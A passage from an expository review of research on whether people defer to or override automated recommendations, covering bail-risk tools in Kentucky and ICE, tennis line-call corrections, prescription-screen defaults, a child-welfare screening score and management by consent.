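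McLaughlin and Spiess also show that loss aversion leads to the same equations. If the recommended action is the reference point and losses count λ times as much as gains, the extra loss from each mistake is (λ − 1) times its ordinary loss. With λ = 3, the extra loss from a needless stop is 2, which gives the 25% threshold again. The extra loss from a missed failure is 18, so advice to stop would lower the threshold to 1/28, or about 4%. A loss-averse operator would therefore follow the system too readily whether it recommended stopping or continuing, while an operator who fears blame might do so for only one of these recommendations. When the system recommends continuing, an observer can't tell from an operator's decisions alone whether she fears loss or blame.

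The effort of overriding a machine affects operators differently from a penalty for needless stops. In a variant of the model, any departure from the recommendation takes a fixed amount of effort, even if it is correct, as it would if every override required a long form. If that effort counts as 2 in the model's units, the threshold rises to (1 + 2)/(1 + 9) = 30%. If it counts as 9 or more, the operator lets the machine fail even when she is certain that it will. A penalty for needless stops can't have this effect, because an operator who is certain of a failure knows that stopping is necessary. So if staff are ignoring faults they are sure about, their manager should check how much work an override takes before checking whether staff fear blame.

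In the main model, the more people stand to lose personally by disagreeing with a recommendation, the more often they follow it and the worse the final decisions are, because they act less on what they alone know. The harm is greatest in noisy cases, where any choice might be wrong. In some settings, a person who is afraid to disagree does worse with recommendations than without any, so McLaughlin and Spiess propose withholding some recommendations in borderline cases. People whose own priorities are poor are an exception. For example, an operator who cares too little about missed failures might make better decisions if she were afraid to ignore a warning.

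These results depend on the model's assumptions, and McLaughlin and Spiess did not estimate how severe the personal consequences are in practice. Albright's work on bail hearings in Kentucky suggests that a recommendation can change the consequences a judge faces for a lenient decision.

### Umpires whom a machine can overrule

Professional tennis umpires make real decisions that can be reliably checked. Hawk-Eye, a camera system, works out where a ball landed with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. From March 2006, players could challenge an umpire's call at a growing number of top tournaments, and Hawk-Eye could overturn it in front of the crowd. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, compared calls in men's singles matches before and after the change. They could check the earlier calls because some tournaments already ran the cameras for television.

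A call of "in" lets the point continue, and a call of "out" stops it, so an umpire who calls a ball in is much like an operator who leaves a machine running. Overall, umpires' mistakes on balls within 100 millimetres of the line fell by 8%, or 1.1 percentage points. But on balls that landed out by no more than 20 millimetres, mistakes rose by 34%, or 8.5 points, which implies an increase from about 25% to about 34%. On the closest balls, umpires had become 6.2 points more likely to call "in", so they stopped fewer points by mistake but missed more balls that were out.

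From these changes, Almog and colleagues estimated that umpires cared 37% more about wrongly stopping a point once a machine could overrule them. An umpire who had cared equally about wrongly stopping a point and wrongly letting one continue would then need to be about 58% certain that a ball was out before calling it, up from 50%.

The umpires probably weren't worried about their jobs, because the tour didn't use Hawk-Eye to assess them during this period. Television viewers could already see Hawk-Eye's calls before the change. The change added corrections on court, which Almog and colleagues connect with shame and with angry players and crowds.

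However, an umpire who cared only about fair results, and not about embarrassment, might also have started to lean towards "in". When a player successfully challenges a wrong "in", the point ends as it should have. After a wrong "out", the rally can't be resumed, so the umpire has to replay the point or award it to the challenger. Almog and colleagues count this inability to restore the right outcome as one of the psychological costs, so their 37% figure combines concern for fairness with fear of embarrassment.

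The umpires also made their calls before seeing the machine's, whereas an operator usually sees the recommendation first. The study therefore supports the idea that people risk different mistakes when they know they might be corrected, but it doesn't test whether people defer to a recommendation they have already seen.

### Does following a machine relieve people of responsibility?

People may also go along with a machine if doing so makes them feel less responsible for what follows. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied this feeling in 274 online participants who supervised a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten critical situations, such as bad weather, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all of them. The screen always listed six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose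 from, depending on the group. In the last situation every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than each of the groups with two, four or six actions, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Participants with no real choice also felt that they had known less and had done less to cause the crash, but they didn't hold the developer more responsible than the other groups did.

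These results are weak evidence against the idea that people follow machines to ease their conscience. Two options were enough to keep people feeling responsible, and an operator with a working veto has at least two. But the options have to be able to affect the outcome. Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions, and Faas and colleagues suspect this was because rejecting everything couldn't save the drone. A stop button that takes effect too late to prevent the harm would also fail to give the operator a real choice.

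The drone experiment is much weaker evidence about blame from other people. Participants had no manager or professional record to worry about, and the questions were about how they felt, not their willingness to overrule the AI. The Canadian judges and lawyers who preferred tools they didn't think were reliable did worry about professional risk. Someone can feel fully responsible for a decision and still follow the system because she would have to explain overriding it to a disciplinary panel.

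### When is it rational to stay with the default?

An operator can be right to keep a default. In the factory example, continuing is the better choice whenever the chance of failure is below 10%, even though some machines will then fail while she is responsible for them.

An operator can also have good reason not to check a machine. Suppose a check uses time and attention worth 0.1 units and always reveals whether the machine is about to fail, and a missed failure causes a loss of 9 units. If she would otherwise let the machine run, and it fails with probability p, the check saves 9p units on average, so it is worth doing when p is above about 1.1%. Skipping the check is sensible for a machine that fails once in a thousand runs. If a missed failure caused a loss of 900 units instead, she should check that same machine every time.

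Following the default as advice is rational when the default adds to what the operator already knows, but operators may count the same evidence twice. For example, a nurse may treat a normal reading on a pump's display and a silent alarm as two separate reasons for confidence when both depend on the same sensor.

Regret and blame differ from the other reasons because they can make staying with a default rational for the operator but bad for everyone else. The factory worker who continues at 20% is responding sensibly to how her manager treats her, and the manager could change her decision by ending the awkward meetings. Regret matters too, but much less than an injury to a patient, so a nurse's wish to avoid it doesn't justify leaving a dangerous dose running.

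Sometimes the best reason to keep a default is that the operator can still change it later. If stopping a furnace would ruin a day's production and a new temperature reading is due in a minute, it may be worth waiting for the reading. Waiting only makes sense if the furnace can't do serious damage in that minute.

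## Does an automated recommendation act as a default for judges and doctors?

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides over the phone, usually within a few minutes, whether the defendant has to put up money to leave jail before trial. In 2011 the state began recommending a decision to the judge, without changing how it measured the defendant's risk. Most institutions instead introduce a score and a recommendation together, so researchers can't tell which one changed people's decisions.

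### Kentucky's presumption against money bail

Pretrial officers, who work for the courts, scored each defendant with a checklist of 12 questions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the points. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a previous misdemeanour conviction added two. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Someone with a pending case, a misdemeanour conviction, a missed court date and a history of drug abuse scored 13, a moderate risk. If the new charge was also a serious felony, the total was 14, a high risk. On the phone, the officer told the judge the risk level but not the total.

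From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk ones. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

The recommendation to release people without money bail was a large change from existing practice. It covered about 90% of cases, while judges had been releasing people this way in only 32%. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff below 4 points instead of below 14, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025).

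The presumption was a weak default, since judges still had to decide every case, but they now had to explain a decision only if it departed from the presumption. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), two economists who examined the reform, call the presumption a "presumptive default".

### Separating the recommendation from the score

Albright argues that a judge who has already heard that a defendant is "moderate risk" learns nothing more about the defendant from a rule that recommends release for all moderate-risk defendants. If recommendations work only by informing people, the law should not have changed that judge's decisions.

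Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. The recommendation increased decisions to release without money bail by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, a rise of about half from a base of 31%.

Part of that increase could still have come from the score. The law required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which they could previously skip, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. To remove this effect, Albright looked at defendants just on either side of the cut-offs.

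After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail for defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk than for those just above it. The recommendation explains only some of that gap. Defendants above the line also carried the "high" label, and more of them had a previous felony conviction. Before the law, when only those two differences existed, the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.

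This subtraction assumes that judges had always heard the risk level. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the law made the same recommendation on both sides. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. Albright took the ratio, 0.80, as the share of earlier cases in which judges had used the risk level. In the other 20%, the risk level was new to them. Its effect at the upper line could be at most 6.5/0.80, or about 8.1 points, so it could account for no more than 0.20 × 8.1 = 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation therefore added between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges waived money bail 16% of the time just above the line, so this is an increase of 30–40%.

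The true figure could easily lie outside that range, because the range allows for doubt about the label but treats each measured gap as exact. The gaps from before the law come from less than three months of cases, and the 80% estimate depends on a two-point difference that was not statistically significant. The 6.2-point effect was significant, so the recommendation probably influenced decisions at the margin.

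Albright's second check uses people arrested for a misdemeanour who scored zero, meaning they had no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. A judge can see that such a person is low risk without a score, so hearing the risk level should change little. Release without money bail still rose by 14–15 percentage points in this group, from 66%.

Albright attributes these results to judges' desire to avoid blame, since a judge who follows the recommendation can point to the legislature if the defendant commits another crime. The results fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if judges felt bound to respect a new law, or if some of them couldn't think of a reason to give the officer. The same recommendation from a software company, with no statute behind it, might have had less effect.

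### Easy cases moved more than hard ones

The 30–40% increase makes the recommendation look most powerful near the cut-off, partly because so few defendants there had been getting lenient decisions. Another measure is how many of the judges' harsher decisions it changed. The figures below use Albright's simpler comparison with high-risk cases, so they may partly reflect judges newly hearing the risk level.

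| Defendants | Released without money bail before the law | Increase after the law | Share of harsher decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0, all charges | 60% | 14.8 points | 37% |
| Score of 0, misdemeanours only | 66% | 14–15 points | about 43% |
| Score of 13 | 18% | 10.1 points | 12% |

Before the law, judges set money bail for or detained 40 of every 100 defendants with a score of 0. After the law, they released about 15 of those 40 without money bail. For defendants with a score of 13, judges had set money bail or ordered detention for 82 of every 100, and after the law they released about 10 of those 82 without money bail.

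This seems to contradict the line-call experiment, in which people leaned towards the default only when the judgement was hard. But judges may have set bail for first-time misdemeanour defendants out of routine or to protect themselves from criticism, and probably not because they were unsure about them. A law recommending release gives judges a reason to stop. A defendant with 13 points has a substantial record, and many judges presumably thought money bail was necessary, so a recommendation that added no new facts gave them little reason to change their minds.

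### Why the same reform looked like a failure

Stevenson and Doleac say the Kentucky reform had little effect. They found that the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overriding the presumption in favor of doing so about two thirds of the time. The pretrial release rate rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the recommendation, release among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points.

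Most of the disagreement arises because the figures measure different outcomes. Albright counted decisions to waive money bail, while the four-point rise is in the share of people who got out of jail by any route, including by paying. A defendant who would have paid $500 and gone home that evening now goes home without paying, which changes his bail decision but not whether he counts as released. Many defendants were evidently in this position, since 63% were getting out when judges waived money bail in only about a third of cases. Stevenson's result for release without bail was close to Albright's. The Intercept, citing her 2018 study, gives an increase of 13 points in the months after the law.

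The high override rate is also compatible with a real effect. If a recommendation raises the share of lenient decisions from 16% to 22%, that is an increase of almost 40%, even though judges still reject the recommendation in 78% of cases. An override rate shows how far a recommendation is from what people want to do. To learn whether the recommendation influences them, a researcher has to know what they would have done without it.

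The two studies also cover different people and periods. Albright's 30–40% applies to defendants near one cut-off, and she left out offences for which the same law told police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest. Her data end in June 2013. Stevenson followed defendants for longer and found that by early 2016 more than half of the initial increase had disappeared, and the overall release rate had fallen below its level before the reform. Kentucky had switched to a different scoring tool in 2013, but The Intercept reports that the switch did not change how many people were released.

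"Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Nobody monitored how they used the scores, and they faced no penalty for ignoring them. Unlike a pension default, which stays in place until someone changes it, Kentucky's presumption had to overcome the judge's habits on every call.

Judges also varied widely around the average. Some released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and others released almost none. The presumption can't have been much of a default for the second group. The Intercept describes a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black.

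An override can have severe consequences for the defendant. Police arrested Demontez Campbell for burglary after what he described as a domestic dispute. He got a moderate rating, the level at which the law favours release without money bail. The authorities considered him a flight risk because his official address was an hour's drive away, although he lived in the house where police arrested him. The judge set bail at $15,000, which Campbell couldn't pay. He spent six months in jail and then pleaded guilty.

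### Recommendations that go against the decision-maker's interests

Kentucky's judges are elected, and Stevenson and Doleac argue that voters punish mistaken releases much more than needless detentions. The recommendation may have offset some of this pressure to detain, but judges were still publicly responsible for their decisions.

In Virginia a similar reform achieved even less. In 2002 the state adopted a tool to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail to a lighter sentence, such as probation. The median judge diverted only about 40% of the people the tool recommended. The diversion rate among eligible offenders went from 34% to 33%, though full compliance could have raised it by up to 25%. Some judges may have lacked alternatives to jail, but Stevenson and Doleac note that diversion was also low in many of the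 most populous counties.

This may be largely because Virginia officials used the tool only for offenders whom the state's sentencing guidelines had already recommended for prison or jail. A judge therefore had two conflicting official recommendations, and could cite the guidelines to justify a harsh sentence. If recommendations influence people by protecting them from blame, a cautious judge already had that protection from the guidelines and didn't need the tool's recommendation.

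At US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the automated recommendation and the pressure on staff favored the same outcome. ICE uses a risk tool when it decides whether to detain someone facing deportation, and an officer and a supervisor then accept or override the result. In a court declaration made public by the New York civil liberties group NYCLU (2020), an analyst who examined the tool's records concluded that ICE had stopped the tool from recommending bond in about February 2015 and from recommending release in about June 2017.

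Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied the second change. Until 5 June 2017, the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. Afterwards, it never recommended release, referred cases to supervisors two thirds less often, and recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. Hausman compared decisions just before and just after that date and found that releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

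While the tool could still recommend release, officers overrode that advice well over half the time, but they almost never overrode advice to detain. Even so, releases halved when ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release. As in Kentucky, the recommendation had affected people's decisions even though they rejected it more often than not.

After the change, officers became only slightly more willing to release someone against the tool's advice, and the supervisors Hausman observed became more likely to overrule them when they did. An officer who wanted to release someone now had to disagree with the software and persuade a superior. Hausman suggests that officers may have overridden detention advice so rarely because they lacked independence, since he knew of no court where judges behaved this way.

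The size of the recommendation's own effect is uncertain, however, because ICE changed how the tool scored flight risk at the same time. Some officers may have detained people because the screen now showed a higher risk, and would have done so without a recommendation. Hausman says he can't separate the two effects, and Albright makes the same point about Hausman's study. The sudden drop is good evidence that the new software changed decisions, but it is weaker evidence for a default effect than the Kentucky results, because the scoring in Kentucky stayed the same.

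Officials resist leniency in some settings but not others. Virginia's judges overrode 57% of recommendations to divert and 27% of recommendations against it. But in a study of criminal bail that Hausman cites, judges overrode only 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk scores, though the state changed much else in its bail system at the same time. Stevenson and Doleac point out that governors who supported the reform appointed the judges there.

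### Defaults on the prescription screen

Doctors who order drugs electronically face more literal defaults, such as pre-filled values.

Brand-name drugs are a convenient test of defaults because a generic version has the same active ingredient and usually costs much less. In a 2014 study at the University of Pennsylvania, Patel and colleagues examined a new ordering screen in internal medicine clinics that listed only generics at first, so doctors needed an extra step to see the brands. Family medicine clinics kept the old screen for comparison. Across three classes of drug, generic prescribing rose by about five percentage points more in the internal medicine clinics. The difference was about ten points for beta-blockers and four for statins, with no clear difference for drugs that reduce stomach acid.

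The university's health system later tried a stronger default. Prescriptions went out as the generic, whatever name the doctor chose, unless the doctor ticked a box marked "dispense as written". Patel and colleagues reported in 2016 that the generic share rose from about 75% to 98%. They had no comparison group this time, but few other causes could explain such a large and immediate jump.

Under the first design, a doctor in the habit of ordering a brand could still look for it and order it. Under the second, the same doctor could go on choosing the brand name, but the patient would get the generic unless the doctor ticked a box. The 98% therefore means that few doctors cared enough about the brand to tick the box, not that nearly all of them came to prefer generics.

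Deciding how many opioid painkillers to prescribe is harder, because too few pills can leave a patient in pain and leftover pills can contribute to addiction. Chiu and colleagues (2018) studied a hospital system that lowered the preset quantity for prescriptions after surgery from 30 pills to 12. The median prescription fell from 30 pills to 20. The share of prescriptions for exactly 30 pills dropped from about 40% to 13%, while the share for exactly 12 rose from 2% to about 25%. Most surgeons evidently didn't accept the new preset, but many stopped prescribing 30 pills.

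This was a before-and-after comparison at a time when American doctors were already becoming more cautious with opioids, so the default may not explain the whole change. Montoy and colleagues (2020) ran a stronger test in two emergency departments, changing the preset quantity every four weeks in random order. Clinicians prescribed about 0.19 more pills for each pill added to the preset. At that rate, raising the default from 5 pills to 15 adds about two pills to the average prescription. The effect is real but modest, and much smaller than the results for generics would suggest.

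These studies also show how a bad preset does harm. When the surgical screen was preset to 30 pills, two in five patients went home with exactly that number. Refill requests did not rise significantly after the preset was lowered, which suggests that many of those patients hadn't needed all 30. The harm from such a default is hard to notice because no single prescription for 30 pills looks like a mistake.

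In 2013 the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority reviewed 324 hospital reports of errors involving default values in electronic records. Most concerned drugs given at the wrong time, and wrong doses were the next most common problem. Nearly all the patients escaped harm, but in one case a default stop time cancelled an antibiotic and the patient's temperature spiked. These reports can't show how often defaults cause errors, because hospitals report only the errors they notice. The reports also leave out the errors that sensible defaults prevent.

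### When does a professional keep the default?

Professional training doesn't remove the default effect. Judges and doctors both moved towards the preset answer, even when rejecting it took only a few words or one click. How far they moved seems to depend on whether they had a reason to want something else. Few doctors have strong feelings about the brand name of a beta-blocker. An emergency physician prescribing opioids is thinking of a patient with a particular injury, and adjusts the preset number. A judge may firmly believe that releasing a defendant who scores 13 is a mistake, and will also be held responsible if it is.

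Habit can undermine a default or support it. Kentucky's presumption lost its effect over time because judges could keep making their usual decisions with almost no added burden. Habit supported the generic default because the health system had changed what the doctors' usual choice produced. A hospital that wants a safer setting on its pumps will probably get a more lasting result by building it into the steps nurses already take than by displaying a recommendation alongside those steps.

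The ICE tool is the most worrying example for anyone who relies on people to catch a machine's errors. Its officers disagreed with the software most of the time when it recommended release, but stopped disagreeing when it recommended what was also safest for them. Operators who often override a system may therefore rarely correct its errors when those errors favor the option they already find safest.

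## Do people override automated systems when they should?

ICE officers' overrides show which outcome they preferred, but not whether they disagreed with the software when it was wrong. Overrides improve decisions only if operators reject wrong outputs more often than right ones. An operator who rejected outputs at random would correct a few errors, but she would create more than she corrected if the system is usually right.

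A software fault at an American child-welfare hotline gave researchers a rare chance to measure selectivity outside a laboratory.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, or "screen in". In August 2016 the county gave them a program that uses public records, such as past welfare cases and criminal history, to predict whether the authorities will remove each child from home and whether someone will call the hotline about the child again. The program turns each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the call. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the program labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", though workers can still dismiss it with a supervisor's approval.

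Some of the database queries that supplied the program with records wrongly returned zero, so a family with a history of welfare cases could look as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct records and checked how workers had responded to the wrong ones.

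The workers did not follow the scores blindly. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They screened out 43% of the calls labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 34% of all calls labelled mandatory, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

Later decisions about the families support the workers' judgement. When a call is screened in, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15% of the others.

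However, "wrong" in this study means that the displayed score differed from the recalculated one. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to what will happen to a particular child. The workers also may not have noticed any fault. They had heard the call and could look up the correct records, so even a worker who ignored the score would have agreed more with the recalculated score than with the displayed one.

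Workers screened in 71% of the calls that deserved the mandatory label after the program arrived, up from 58% before, so they clearly didn't ignore it. But they screened in these calls at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The displayed score apparently had little influence on these calls, which is reassuring about automation bias but makes it harder to explain why the screen-in rate rose.

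Workers were also worse at recognising scores that were too high. They were less likely to screen in overestimated calls only in the highest band of scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts that found a different imbalance. When clerical errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations, judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh ones but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

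De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the call workers did well partly because they could still see the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. If so, newer workers who have always worked with the program's scores might catch fewer errors.

### Judges who would do better to follow the algorithm

The evidence from bail hearings is much less favourable. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm there predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Release rates still dropped by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched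 from release to detention, which shows that the advice influenced judges, as Albright also found in Kentucky.

Judging these overrides is difficult because court records show how released defendants behaved, but not what the detained ones would have done.

Angelova and colleagues got around this because the court assigns defendants to judges effectively at random at any given time, so all the judges see similar defendants. If a judge released every defendant below a certain risk score, those releases would show how the whole group behaves, including the people whom stricter judges detain. Few judges release everyone, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate, which is the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated a misconduct rate of 14.7% if judges released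 all defendants, and 13.8% if they released only those whom the algorithm recommended releasing. They repeated the calculation for other risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at any release rate.

They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. This matters because a judge may override the algorithm simply to detain more people. If she and the algorithm rate the same people as riskiest, she will do exactly as well as it does at that rate, and she will do worse only if she detains the wrong people.

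On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 points higher than the algorithm's. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be between about 40% and nearly 100%.

The 90% figure depends heavily on the extended line. If the researchers had ignored the random assignment and allowed for every possible behaviour by detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. But many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers didn't have to extend the line far. When they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumptions least favourable to the algorithm beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

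The judges' goals don't seem to explain the result. The law allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the findings were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted missed court dates, new arrests and violent offences separately.

### What the better judges did differently

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm are the best evidence that overrides can help. To find out what set such judges apart, Angelova and colleagues split the 62 judges into "high-skill" and "low-skill" groups. The high-skill group included any judge with less than a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, so the labels are loose. Even so, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was on average 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points higher.

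The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Years of experience made no clear difference, though former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group.

High-skill and low-skill judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked, such as a defendant's address or notes about his mental health. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. High-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so the extra information was helping them, while low-skill judges did worse than the model of theirs.

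Low-skill judges were less likely to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted risk well. They also overreacted to unrelated cases. After a hearing for someone accused of committing a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, low-skill judges' release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. High-skill judges showed no measurable change. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to demographic factors such as race.

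### Hiring managers and shopkeepers

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found a similar problem at 15 firms that hire for low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and encouraged managers to use the ratings but did not require them to. Employees hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer. Longer stays matter to these firms because the median employee leaves after 99 days, and the first weeks are paid training.

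Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant rated higher by the hiring test went unhired. Managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. The managers who made the most exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those recruits should have stayed longest.

The data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would look as if she had rejected them. Managers might also make exceptions to hire people who would leave sooner but do better work. Hoffman and colleagues checked the second possibility at the firms that recorded output per hour and found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive people.

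Kesavan and Kushwaha avoided most of these difficulties by running a randomised experiment, reported in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*. A car-parts retailer used a program that recommended removing poorly performing products from its shops. The company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some shops and ignored them in others chosen at random. The researchers could therefore compare how the same products did with and without the override, which is impossible with a detained defendant.

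Honouring the buyers' overrides of the program reduced profits by 5.77%. But for products new to the market, the overrides raised profits by more than 23%. The program had little sales history for these products, while the buyers could ask their contacts at manufacturers how well a part was selling. Most of the range was older parts, for which the program had plenty of data and the buyers' overrides lost money.

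Every override in this experiment kept a product that was already on the shelf. Some of the bad overrides may therefore reflect status quo bias, with buyers reluctant to drop a familiar part. If so, the recommendation was too weak a default to overcome that reluctance.

### Adjusting a forecast without knowing anything extra

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested people who had no private information. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted American teenagers' percentile ranks in a maths test. They chose to get each set of recommendations from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other saw it already filled in and could change it.

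Letting participants make changes raised the share of choices in favour of the model from 66% to 73%. It also made the final predictions slightly worse, and the average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. The pre-filled answer was a default, but participants changed it 63% of the time, so they weren't reluctant to override it.

In Sele and Chugunova's study, participants adjusted 60% of the recommendations that were furthest from the truth, compared with 64% of the rest. When they did adjust the worst recommendations, they made smaller changes than they made to the others. The researchers conclude that people failed to act as an emergency brake.

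That seems a little harsh. Participants saw the same nine facts about each student that the model had used, and many of the largest errors probably involved students who had done much better or worse than their profile suggested. Nobody could have spotted those errors from the profile. The experiment is better evidence that people will adjust a forecast when they have no good reason to, which makes forecasts less accurate even if each change is small.

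### Why the results differ

Private information explains part of the pattern. The call workers had heard the caller, and the buyers had heard from manufacturers, but the students in Zurich had no information that the model lacked. Yet most bail judges also had extra information and made worse decisions with it. An operator also needs to know how much a fact matters, and it is easy to give too much weight to one such as a missing telephone number.

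The kind of error probably matters more. At the hotline, the program was using false records, and a worker could see the true ones. When a bail algorithm's prediction about a defendant is wrong, the file may contain nothing that contradicts it, because the prediction is about what he will do next month. The same person could be good at catching corrupted data and bad at improving on a forecast made from correct data, so the hotline and bail studies are compatible. Comparing them directly would require knowing whether the call workers also made good decisions when they departed from correctly calculated scores, which De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test.

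A lack of feedback is a plausible explanation, but there is little direct evidence for it. When a released defendant is arrested again, the case usually goes to a different judge, and judges never learn which of the people they detained would have behaved well. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular reports on the people they released. The students got no feedback either. But the buyers worked for a company that tracked its sales closely, and they still kept too many old parts. None of these studies compared people who received feedback with people who didn't.

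Some overrides look wrong only because the system measures one goal and the operator has several. A hotline worker may reasonably dismiss a high-scoring call if the county has just investigated the same family. This defence is weaker for the judges, whose legal goal is narrow, and hardly applies to the buyers, because profit was both what the retailer wanted and what it measured.

### How doubling overrides can do harm

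Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Operators override 60, of which 40 are warranted. Their manager thinks 60 is too few and tells them to challenge the system more often, so they override 120. They had already rejected the recommendations that looked most suspicious, so only 10 of the 60 additional overrides are warranted and the other 50 reject correct recommendations.

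| | Warranted overrides | Needless overrides | Missed errors | Total wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 overrides | 40 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| 120 overrides | 50 | 70 | 50 | 120 |

The operators used to improve the system's results, but now they make them worse. Because they catch more errors than before, a manager who looked only at the errors caught would think the policy had worked.

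Whether the policy is a mistake depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed error is nine times as harmful as a needless override, as in the factory example, the policy reduces total harm from 560 units to 520, and the manager was right. If a missed error is only three times as harmful, the policy raises it from 200 to 220. The two policies are equally good when a missed error is five times as harmful.

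This applies the override threshold to a group of decisions. When a missed error is c times as harmful as a needless override, additional overrides help only if more than 1/(1 + c) of them are warranted. With c = 3, that is 25%. After the policy change, 42% of all overrides are warranted, but the manager needs to compare the threshold with the rate among the additional overrides, which is only 17%.

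Ben Green has criticised oversight policies for assuming that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, and the evidence on judges and hiring managers partly supports him. But the car-parts experiment suggests that limiting when people can override the system would be better than removing them altogether. If the retailer accepted its buyers' overrides only for new products, it would have far fewer overrides and probably higher profits.

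## What happens when the machine acts unless someone stops it?

The car-parts buyers had days to consider an override, but someone supervising an aircraft or a missile battery may have only seconds. If she hasn't decided by then, the machine holds its proposed action under management by consent but carries it out under management by exception.

The two arrangements give different results only for proposals that nobody examines in time. Suppose a system proposes 100 actions, five of them wrong, and the operator has time to examine 60. She catches the three wrong ones among those 60, which leaves 40 unexamined, two of them wrong.

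| | Wrong actions carried out | Right actions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Management by exception | 2 | 0 |
| Management by consent, if she approves only what she has examined | 0 | 38 |
| Management by consent, if she approves the rest unread | 2 | 0 |

Waiting for the operator's consent prevents two wrong actions but also 38 right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as losing a right one, which is plausible for firing a missile but not for a small change of course. But the benefit disappears if a busy operator approves whatever is left in the queue.

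### Pilots who approve what they haven't understood

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested 30 Boeing 757 pilots to see how well consent works. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control), and could disallow actions the aircraft's automation proposed. Every descent contained a conflict that the pilot should have noticed.

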